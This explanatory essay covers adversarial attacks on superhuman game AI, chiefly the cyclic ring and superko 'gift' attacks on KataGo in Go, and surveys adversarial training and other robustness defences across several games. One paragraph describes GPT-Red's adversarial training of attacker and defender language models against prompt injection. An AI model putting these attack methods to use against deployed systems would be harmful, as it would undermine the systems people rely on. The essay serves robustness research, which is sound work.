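A fairer test would train an adversary against a frozen network that imitates people, then have the adversary play people who have never faced it. This would be easiest to try in chess, where such networks already exist. *Maia-2* (2024) presents a network trained on almost a billion games that adjusts its play to a given rating. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes a later system, Maia4All, designed to imitate individual players.

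The adversary would start from random weights, as the one for KataGo did. The researchers would have to check that it lost to ordinary weak players, since otherwise they might have trained a good chess player. They would then stop training it and have each person play it ten times with a long time limit, without discussing the games with anyone. Another group would play ten games against a normal opponent with the same general rating.

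If the adversary's general rating is 1,000 points below the people's, it should score about 0.3%, so 100 people playing their first game against it should lose less than one game in total. Five losses would be strong evidence that the adversary had found a weakness in people. If people lost their first game but won their tenth, their main advantage would be learning from defeat. If they won from the start, they would seem to lack weaknesses like KataGo's, provided the imitation was good enough.

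An imitation network may have faults that people don't share, and the adversary would exploit those as readily as the human ones. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that Maia predicts more than half of people's moves, and tests whether it stays human-like when a stronger program makes some of its side's moves. Maia kept most of the human biases examined, such as a preference for captures and checks, but not people's reluctance to move pieces backwards. An adversary could create much stranger positions than those in this test. Researchers could check for this by showing people positions from the adversary's games and comparing their moves with the network's. The best players would be especially hard to test because their moves remain difficult to model, according to *Maia-2*.

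Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tests the training half in simulation. Each side was a team of a strong engine and a Maia network, and chance decided which teammate made the next move. An engine tuned only to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5% against a team led by ordinary Leela, but the experiment had no human opponents. The Leela odds programs did play real people, after training against imitations of them. But these programs are strong players, their developers keep changing them, and the published results don't separate each person's first game from later ones.

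## Training against attackers

KataGo had encountered hardly any large rings before the cyclic adversary used them against it, so an obvious remedy is to train it on them. *Adversarial training* means training a victim on positions or games taken from attacks on it. Wu began doing this for KataGo in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later trained new adversaries against the improved networks to test how well this had worked, then tried a more thorough version of their own.

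### Three measures of robustness

A victim that no longer loses to one adversary may still lose to another. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge victims by three standards that don't depend on a particular opponent.

*Human robustness* is the absence of game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. The precise definition uses an imagined observer who knows everything about the game and can hand any of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The person doesn't know what happens later. If the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program isn't human robust. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's needless captures that happen to spoil an attack.

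*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games against a victim, using no more computation per move than the victim does. There are endless ways to train an adversary, so nobody can find the true minimum, and each successful attack only sets an upper limit. An attacker could repeat the victim's whole training and get an equally strong player, which would win half its games against the victim. The minimum for a 50% win rate is therefore at most 100% of the victim's training computation, and the useful figure is how far below 100% it falls.

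*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a victim's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers had each victim play a copy of itself that always used 512 visits per move. If a victim needs more search to beat an adversary than to beat this copy, adding search is a poor defense against that attack.

### Training from attack positions

At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions Wu wrote by hand, based on the cyclic adversary's games. He added more positions as Go players found other kinds of ring, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The rest of the training stayed the same.

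This stopped the original adversary, which won 0% of its games against the December 2023 network. But an adversary can train further too. Wang and colleagues had already continued training theirs against a network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. By December, KataGo had received more than twice as much training on rings. Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary further against newer KataGo networks as they came out. It won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536.

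This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had closed off many other ways to beat it, leaving fewer for the adversary to find. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attack to the training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%.

The researchers then trained another adversary, again starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. After only 293 more V100 days, it won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were larger and more elongated than before. Its win rate was still rising, but the researchers stopped because further training had become too expensive.

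Pelrine learned both attacks and used them against the December 2023 network. The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrower attack against KataGo at 512 visits. In many of the failed games, KataGo detected the danger in time. He finally won by making his last preparatory move threaten a valuable capture elsewhere in KataGo's group, so that it looked like an ordinary move to gain points. The attack with larger rings was easier, and he won on his third attempt even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

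### The gift attack

KataGo had at least one weakness besides rings. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had learned to use rings, hoping it would find a different weakness. The new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones at the wrong moment.

The attack depends on *superko*, a rule that prevents endless games by forbidding moves that repeat an earlier position. In the version these games used, a position counts as repeated if the stones are arranged the same way, no matter whose turn it is.

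Suppose KataGo has one stone inside an adversary group that is dead because it has only one eye. KataGo adds a second stone beside the first, which gains nothing, and the adversary captures both by placing a single stone. Normally KataGo could capture that stone immediately, but doing so would recreate the board position from before KataGo added its second stone, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses its next turn to make a second eye, so the group is now alive.

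KataGo could escape by making a serious threat elsewhere. Once the attacker answered, the board position would have changed and the recapture would be legal. The attacker therefore has to avoid leaving weaknesses that KataGo could threaten.

In one game on the project's page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye in a dead group at the top of the board, after which any such offer would be a mistake. KataGo made one at move 344, and three moves later the group had its second eye. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

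KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, Wu reported that changing the superko rule made no difference to the network's predictions for these positions. The shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and superko doesn't matter. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and applied this to the rare case where it isn't. That would be a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, and a more specific one than anyone has established for rings.

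Wu also noted that the disaster is only two or three moves away, so search corrects this mistake more easily than the one about rings. Consistent with this, Pelrine won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could still set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. After Wu added positions from this attack to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

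Older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions, so the weakness probably isn't a side effect of training on rings. Nobody seems to have noticed the weakness until an adversary found it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of attackers by training the victim and the adversary in turn. They began with the 2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

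The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training. These were also complete games, so nobody had to choose positions by hand. The victim played the rest against itself so that it wouldn't get worse at ordinary Go.

At 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against. It could also beat earlier adversaries, probably helped by having their games in its training data. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries play badly by ordinary standards.

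Attacking took longer, but every adversary still used a ring. One built a small living group inside it, and another built a very large one. Some later adversaries built shapes that included a ko, and the last settled on a small diamond of four stones. That adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The last adversary had an advantage because its predecessors had practised against every earlier victim. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries that had never played those intermediate victims. One started from the early version of the original adversary that didn't yet use rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and had similar results.

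The first of these gets the victim to build a ring in an unusual way, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. The ring is made partly of *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects through the other, so the joint is normally very secure. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and then threatens to split the joints. The victim connects them one after another until the ring runs out of liberties and is captured. It could have saved the ring by capturing some of the adversary's loose stones.

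The other adversary passes on its first few turns. The researchers aren't sure what this achieves.

The table lists the attacks on defended networks. The last column compares the computation used in training, including what each adversary inherited from earlier ones.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
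| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
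| | | 4,096 | 4% | |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ring, after passing at the start | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% | |

The nine rounds did help. The original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, while the two additional adversaries, using roughly similar compute, won about 5% against the hardened one. With enough search, the hardened network handled those two attacks fairly well, but it did not meet the human standard against any of the three adversaries. Searching sixteen times as much only cut the last adversary's win rate from 59% to 42%.

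The final victim also became weaker at ordinary Go. With both sides at 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from, a drop of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness, but a large loss would be unacceptable in a program that people use mainly for ordinary games.

Computing power limited the experiment. Training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 GPU days over the nine rounds, 18 times the 282 needed to train the victims. In three of the later rounds, the researchers stopped training the adversary before it could reliably beat a victim using even 16 visits of search, so the next victim had only a weak attack to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show how robust a program would become after nine rounds with a strong adversary each time.

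### One problem for people, many for the network

Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between the rings hardly matter to a human player. In the cyclic attacks they illustrate, the adversary's stones inside the ring have few liberties, and a person can capture them before the opponent captures the ring. Someone who can beat one version could almost certainly beat the rest. Against the gift attack, a person would keep the two stones.

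The researchers, who know Go well, estimate that an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time. They didn't test this on amateurs, but it is plausible because the rule of capture is the same whatever is inside the ring.

Wu suggests why the network may need so many separate lessons. Even without rings, some fights between surrounded groups are difficult for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Self-play covers these ordinary fights fairly well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. The network therefore has many separate faults. An adversary needs to find only one to win and then has little reason to look for others, so each attack reveals only a small part of the problem.

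This also limits the comparison with people. A person may recognise every ring as the same kind of danger and still misread a complicated fight around one. The adversaries' rings are informative because the right answer is easy for a human, but harder ring positions surely exist.

KataGo also gets far more examples than a person does. In mid-November 2026, volunteers were producing about 408,000 training games a week for it, and even 0.08% of them would come to about 17,000 games a year. Wu said on the *All Things Go* podcast (published in edited form by Go Magic) that a person can often understand the main idea from only a few examples.

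### Whether enough attacks could close the gap

Defenders can reply that attacks are beginning to require more compute. The last adversary of the nine rounds took 7,337 V100 GPU days in total, more than three times as many as the original. The adversary that used bamboo joints stopped improving when the final victim searched deeply, whereas the original adversary had quickly begun to succeed at high visit counts as well.

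But this is only true of some attacks. The bamboo-joint adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 V100 days, sooner than the original adversary did against a network with no defence. Attackers can also reuse old adversaries. The researchers did this to beat the May 2024 network after 293 extra V100 days, although KataGo's training had by then included ring positions for well over a year.

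A better argument for the defence is that any attack is easy to fix once found. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They suggest looking for more efficient ways to produce varied attacks, or for training methods that help the victim learn more from each one. Nine rounds, several of them with weak adversaries, are too few to rule out full robustness.

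The computation needed to train against attackers depends heavily on how much the victim learns from each attack. An average round of attack took about 570 V100 days. If the victim learned only one of the 6,561 combinations in the earlier example of eight features with three values each from every round, covering them all would take, as a rough estimate, 3.7 million V100 days, or 90 times the computation used for the May 2024 network. The victim surely learns more than one combination per round, but nobody has measured how many.

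Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and defending models against each other on a large scale. The attacks included prompt injections, texts meant to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its proper ones. In separate tests, the defenders' resistance to attacks rose almost steadily during training. Defenders that faced an improving attacker ended up more robust than those that faced a fixed one.

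This suggests that variety and scale help, at least for language models. However, Go programs also learned to resist many attacks, and researchers found their remaining faults by freezing them and training a new adversary against them. Good results on a fixed set of tests, even one not used in training, can't replace training a new adversary. Language models also have different faults from Go programs, so progress on prompt injection is little evidence that Go programs can learn to handle rings.

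### KataGo in late 2026

The latest direct evidence about KataGo's robustness comes from attacks on its May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger networks that the KataGo project began releasing that month, because their attack software couldn't run them without extra work. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack on a later network.

KataGo has since begun using transformer networks. According to the project's training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support them. The project uploaded the first transformer to its public training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to the new networks. In September, the developers reported that training was going well, but they suspected that problems in it were keeping the new networks below their full strength. By mid-November, the project's strongest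 reliably rated network was a transformer. The developers' announcements don't mention rings or tests against adversaries.

KataGo's new transformer design might help. Ju and colleagues found that a network with some transformer blocks lost less often to the original cyclic adversary. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer still lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it. KataGo's transformers differ from both, and the project had years of ring positions to train on, so neither result shows how well they would do.

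In the same podcast conversation, which Go Magic published in March 2026, before the switch, Wu said the basic research problem remained unsolved, although KataGo now judged most of the known positions correctly. The original attack would therefore probably fail against the current version. A newly trained adversary would probably still find a way to win, judging by what happened to every network researchers have attacked so far, but how much training it would need against the 2026 networks is unknown.

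## Training with varied opponents, structured models and learning during play

Adding known attacks to a program's training has not made it safe from new ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest other defences, such as training against a wider range of opponents or letting a program keep learning after its release. Researchers have also built agents that learn a game's objects and rules, as people seem to do. Most of these ideas come from games other than Go.

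### What self-play guarantees in theory

Mathematicians have proved that some forms of self-play lead to unexploitable play in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The oldest is *fictitious play*, from 1951. In each round, the learner finds the best response to the average of its earlier strategies and adds this response to the average. The exploitability of the average falls towards zero over time.

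Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and a learner starts with rock and trains only against its latest version. It learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version loses every game to its best response, so exploitability stays at 1, the maximum, even though each version beats the one before.

In fictitious play, the learner also keeps changing its move, but each change affects the average less. In this example, the learner breaks ties by taking the move that beats its previous one.

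| Rounds | Rock, paper and scissors chosen so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | 0.111 |
| 90 | 31, 29, 30 | 0.011 |

The learner plays the average by picking one of its earlier versions at random before each game. The latest version on its own is still as exploitable as before.

In Go, both players see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require randomness. But the proof also assumes that the learner finds a true best response in every round, which KataGo's self-play doesn't do, so KataGo's losses don't contradict the theory. To find one, KataGo would have had to discover the ring attack against itself, which took a separate adversary thousands of GPU days of training for that purpose alone.

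Even with good responses, fictitious play can be slow, because each round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem and the method may need many rounds (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*).

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind tried to make self-play more varied in the later version of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of twelve agents that trained for 44 days, with almost 900 saved copies of them used as opponents.

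Three *main agents* learned to beat everyone. They played against themselves and past members of the league, and more often against the opponents that usually beat them. Three *main exploiters* trained only against the current main agents, to find those agents' weaknesses. Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters sometimes restarted from a network that imitated human players, which kept them from all settling on the same strategy.

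DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everybody. The league thus gives agents some of the help that human players get from their community.

The researchers tested parts of the design in smaller experiments. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These additions also raised the score from 6% to 62% in a comparison of whole leagues meant to measure exploitability. Plain self-play produced a rating almost as high as a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but the agent forgot more. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Human games mattered even more, since an agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149.

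AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly.

The game records suggest that AlphaStar still had weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that strong players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers. When the researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's training, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agents. The same problem limited the later rounds of attack and defence in Go.

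Their own program, ROA-Star, gives exploiters a particular strategy to pursue. Some refine strategies that already work well for the main agent, and others try ones it has hardly explored. ROA-Star won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals. Three of them played it 20 times each, which gave them some chance to find a repeatable weakness, but none of the three won more than half of their games.

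### Response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, is a more systematic way to build a pool of opponents. The algorithm, introduced in 2017, repeats four steps:

1. Have all the agents in the pool play one another and record their average scores.
2. Calculate the mixture of these agents that the others in the pool can exploit least.
3. Train a new agent to beat that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the pool.

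If the pool starts with an agent that always plays rock, the first new agent plays paper. The least exploitable mixture is then paper every time, so the next agent plays scissors. With all three in the pool, the best mixture is a third of each, and no new agent can gain anything.

In a large game the pool may have to be enormous. The third step can also fail, because if training misses a weakness in the mixture, the algorithm treats the mixture as safe. PSRO would therefore protect a Go program from rings only if one of its new agents learned to build them.

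*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can read. This could make it easier to identify the idea behind an attack, which took expert analysis for KataGo's adversaries.

Rudolph and colleagues compared PSRO and three other specialised methods with three simpler ones. The simpler methods shift probability towards moves that led to good results, keep some randomness and limit the size of each change. The researchers used five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The games were small enough that they could calculate exploitability exactly, so the result didn't depend on how well an attacker had been trained.

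Over 7,000 training runs, none of the specialised methods did better than the simple ones, and PSRO mostly did much worse. But four of the games were quite similar, every run stopped after 10 million steps, and the study tested only the original version of PSRO. One of the researchers, Samuel Sokota, had also helped develop one of the simple methods. The team published its tuning results so that others could check whether the comparison was fair.

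### Regularised learning in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Good play requires some randomness, because an opponent could exploit a predictable arrangement. In 2022 DeepMind presented DeepNash, which learned the game with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. Once the learned policy settled, it became the new reference.

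The method that Sokota helped develop, magnetic mirror descent, uses a similar penalty. At each update, it chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E[q] − α · D(π, ρ) − (1/η) · D(π, π′)

Here E[q] is the average value of the moves that π would choose, ρ is the reference policy, and π′ is the policy before the update. D measures how much two policies differ. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the reference, and a larger η allows bigger updates.

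Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, and trains against itself with η = 0.3. Without the penalty (α = 0), the imbalance moves from one choice to the next and grows by about 1.5% per update, so it is more than four times as large after 100 updates. With α = 0.2 and a reference that plays each move a third of the time, the imbalance shrinks by about 4% per update, and about 1% of it remains after 100 updates. The penalty therefore stops the cycling without a pool of old opponents.

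DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website and, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ranked third there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why these results are weak evidence that DeepNash was hard to exploit. Most top players had left the site, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use repeatedly. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can now train an adversary against it.

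Sokota and colleagues tested their own program, Ataraxos, more thoroughly. Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players ever, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

Two parts of the program's design deal with unfamiliar opponents. It predicts hidden pieces using a network trained on its own games. The researchers randomly switched off parts of that network during training so that it would work better against people, who play differently. During a game, a penalty keeps the program's search from straying far from its trained policy. Without this penalty, the program's rating dropped from 2,218 to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks in its own network that other opponents didn't share.

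Plain self-play can also produce an agent that does well in repeated games against a skilled human. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online war game with hidden information, using only the current version of itself as an opponent. It won 189 of 256 games against one of the two highest-rated human players. For these games, they averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training updates. They suggest that this average keeps responses to opponents that the newest version no longer meets, somewhat as fictitious play does.

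These results show that strong players can't easily beat such agents, even over many games, but they are weaker evidence of how the agents would do against odd opponents. People studied with KataGo for years without finding the ring attack, so a few hundred games against experts who are trying to play well could fail to reveal a similar weakness.

### Searching for hard situations

Another approach varies the situation as well as the opponent to expose the agent's weak points. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a thesis posted in December 2025, presents two such methods. Both search for situations with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's result and the result that better play would have achieved in the same situation. Impossible situations have no regret, because better play wouldn't help, so the search skips them.

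The first method, MAESTRO, trains an agent in two-player games whose maps or racetracks can change. It keeps a pool of opponents and, for each one, a list of the environments where the agent had high regret. It then trains the agent on the combinations with the highest regret. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest environment separately could miss these combinations, since an opponent may be hard to beat only on certain maps.

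The second method, MADRID, looks for weaknesses in a finished agent. Samvelyan used it on TiZero, a strong agent for a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores situations with the ball in each area. It makes small changes to a stored situation, lets both TiZero and a reference agent play from there, and keeps the new version if TiZero's regret is higher. The weaknesses it found include mistakes with the offside rule.

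The comparison with a reference agent resembles Tseng and colleagues' definition of human robustness, which depends on whether a person would have avoided the mistake. A similar search in Go could look through altered board positions for ones that KataGo misplays but another player handles well. This would automate what Michael Dennis did by hand when he built the position that helped inspire the attack on KataGo. A reference player would be hard to find, because other strong Go programs also misjudge rings.

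### Partners who don't sabotage the game

Adversarial training has a further problem in cooperative games, where both players share a score. An adversary rewarded for lowering its partner's score can refuse to cooperate. The partner learns nothing from this, because no way of playing would improve the score.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game in which one player has two moves and the partner has three. Two of the partner's moves each suit a different one of the player's moves, while the third loses both of them a point whatever the player does. An ordinary adversary always picks the third. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require that the adversary's strategy be the best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out the third move, and the player learns to split evenly between its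 two moves, which earns at least 0.5 on average with any adversary that meets the requirement.

To apply this to larger games, the researchers give the adversary a separate training partner, the *manipulator*. They train the adversary only to score well with the manipulator, and they train the manipulator to adjust its play so that the adversary learns habits that work badly with the victim. After training, they discard the manipulator.

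One experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals in a small kitchen. An agent trained through self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. It had learned to expect the cooks to move round each other clockwise, but the adversary moved anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it. Most people would probably step aside after the first collision, but the experiment didn't test people.

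The same research tested defences in a simple game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour. An agent trained through self-play scored 0.98 with itself but 0.16 with one kind of newly trained adversary. An agent that had trained with adversaries under the new rule scored 0.84 against the same kind of attack.

The method's extra requirement would have no effect in Go, because an adversary that makes KataGo lose is also winning, so its strategy is already a best response. The requirement matters for agents that work with people, whose unusual habits may be sensible.

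### Agents that build a model of the game

An agent could also be harder to surprise if it understood more of the game. Tsividis, Tenenbaum and colleagues say that people form a theory of a new game and use it to plan. Theory-based reinforcement learning gives agents the same ability. Their agent, EMPA, writes its theory as a small program, revises it when something unexpected happens and simulates possible plans before acting.

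EMPA learned 90 Atari-style games about as efficiently as people, within minutes of play. In the unaltered version of Dubey and colleagues' game, a deep reinforcement learning agent needed over a thousand times as many actions as people. EMPA didn't play that game, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much experience a good model can save.

Its successors use language models to write the theory. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) presents TheoryCoder, which starts with general concepts such as "move to". A language model uses observations of the game to write a Python program that predicts the effect of each action. TheoryCoder plans with the general concepts, then uses the program to work out the individual steps. It solved a range of grid-based games on which language models did poorly when asked to write a strategy directly.

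People had to write TheoryCoder's general concepts by hand. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes a later version that learns these concepts itself, and that learns faster and processes less text than other agents based on language models.

These agents show that a machine can learn from few examples if it learns with the right concepts. But a model of the rules alone wouldn't fix KataGo's weakness, because its search already applies the rules of Go exactly. KataGo has no reliable way to judge from the rules whether a large group will survive, short of playing out every line. A theory-based Go program would need to evaluate positions using concepts such as "surrounded group" and "eye" that hold for any shape. Supplying such information may not be enough, since KataGo already receives a count of each group's liberties, and the Atari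 agents that received lists of objects still learned shortcuts.

Nobody seems to have built a strong Go program this way. The games these agents have learned are also much easier to describe in a short program than a professional's judgement of a Go position.

### Learning during play

A person who loses a huge group to an odd opponent can change plans in the next game. The simplest way for a program to do the same would be to record its games and avoid any line that had already lost. This would stop an attacker from repeating the same moves, but the cyclic adversary can reach a ring by many routes, so the program would also have to recognise what the losing games had in common.

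Further training can teach a program some of this, but the victim programs in the nine rounds of attack and defence needed about a month of GPU time per round and still lost to new kinds of ring. To learn between games, a program would need a method that was much faster and generalised better.

Tseng and colleagues also mention *stateful* defences, which keep a record of earlier encounters and change the victim while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This could work for a program available only through a website, because its owner would see thousands of strange games and could respond. It would offer little protection to KataGo, since an attacker can download a copy, freeze it and practise in private. The public version would then have no record of the practice games when the attacker used the finished attack against it.

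A program could also react within a single game, for example by searching longer after a surprise. But for KataGo, the surprise usually comes only when the ring can no longer be saved.

ROA-Star adjusts during a game, although its network stays fixed. Part of it predicts what the opponent is building out of sight, and during training it earned a reward for scouting that made these predictions more accurate. Huang and colleagues added the predictions and the reward because AlphaStar rarely scouted and was slow to react to unusual strategies. The results against professionals don't show how much the predictions helped, because ROA-Star also had improved exploiters. ROA-Star can recognise only the kinds of strategy its training prepared it for.

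People who are warned about an attack can learn to defend against it without first losing to it. Tseng and colleagues say the ring attack is simple enough that people can explain to novices how to defend against it. KataGo's network cannot take in such an explanation, so Wu could teach it about rings only through training positions.

Language models can take advice in words, which sometimes helps. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, GPT-5.4 made much better choices when the researchers told it what its opponent expected. But a model that knows rings are dangerous could still misjudge one, and the language model LoGos had trouble recognising when a large group was down to its last liberty. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers explain the attack to a Go-playing model and then have it play an adversary.

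### Which methods have faced new adversaries

Training against varied opponents made agents harder to beat in a small test. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), the researchers trained agents against a population of opponents in two simple simulated games, then trained new adversaries to beat them. The adversaries could still win, but they needed more training than they did against agents from ordinary self-play. Larger populations gave more protection.

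Lauffer and colleagues likewise trained new attackers against their defended agents, though only in the coin game. Rudolph and colleagues calculated the best response exactly, which is a stricter test than any trained adversary but is possible only in small games.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, which approached unexploitable play in a small poker game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that agents trained this way are still vulnerable to an adversary that learns which of their legal actions to take away, and that further training didn't help them recover. No opponent in Go or poker can take away legal actions, so the result shows only that resistance to ordinary opponents doesn't protect against every kind of attack.

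The larger systems (AlphaStar, ROA-Star, DeepNash, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent) have played strong people, other programs or both, but there seem to be no published results for any of them against an adversary trained to beat the finished agent. Theory-based agents have mostly played games without a thinking opponent. In Go, learning during play is still only a proposal. Researchers have tested only two defences in Go against newly trained adversaries, adversarial training and a different network design, and the adversaries beat both.
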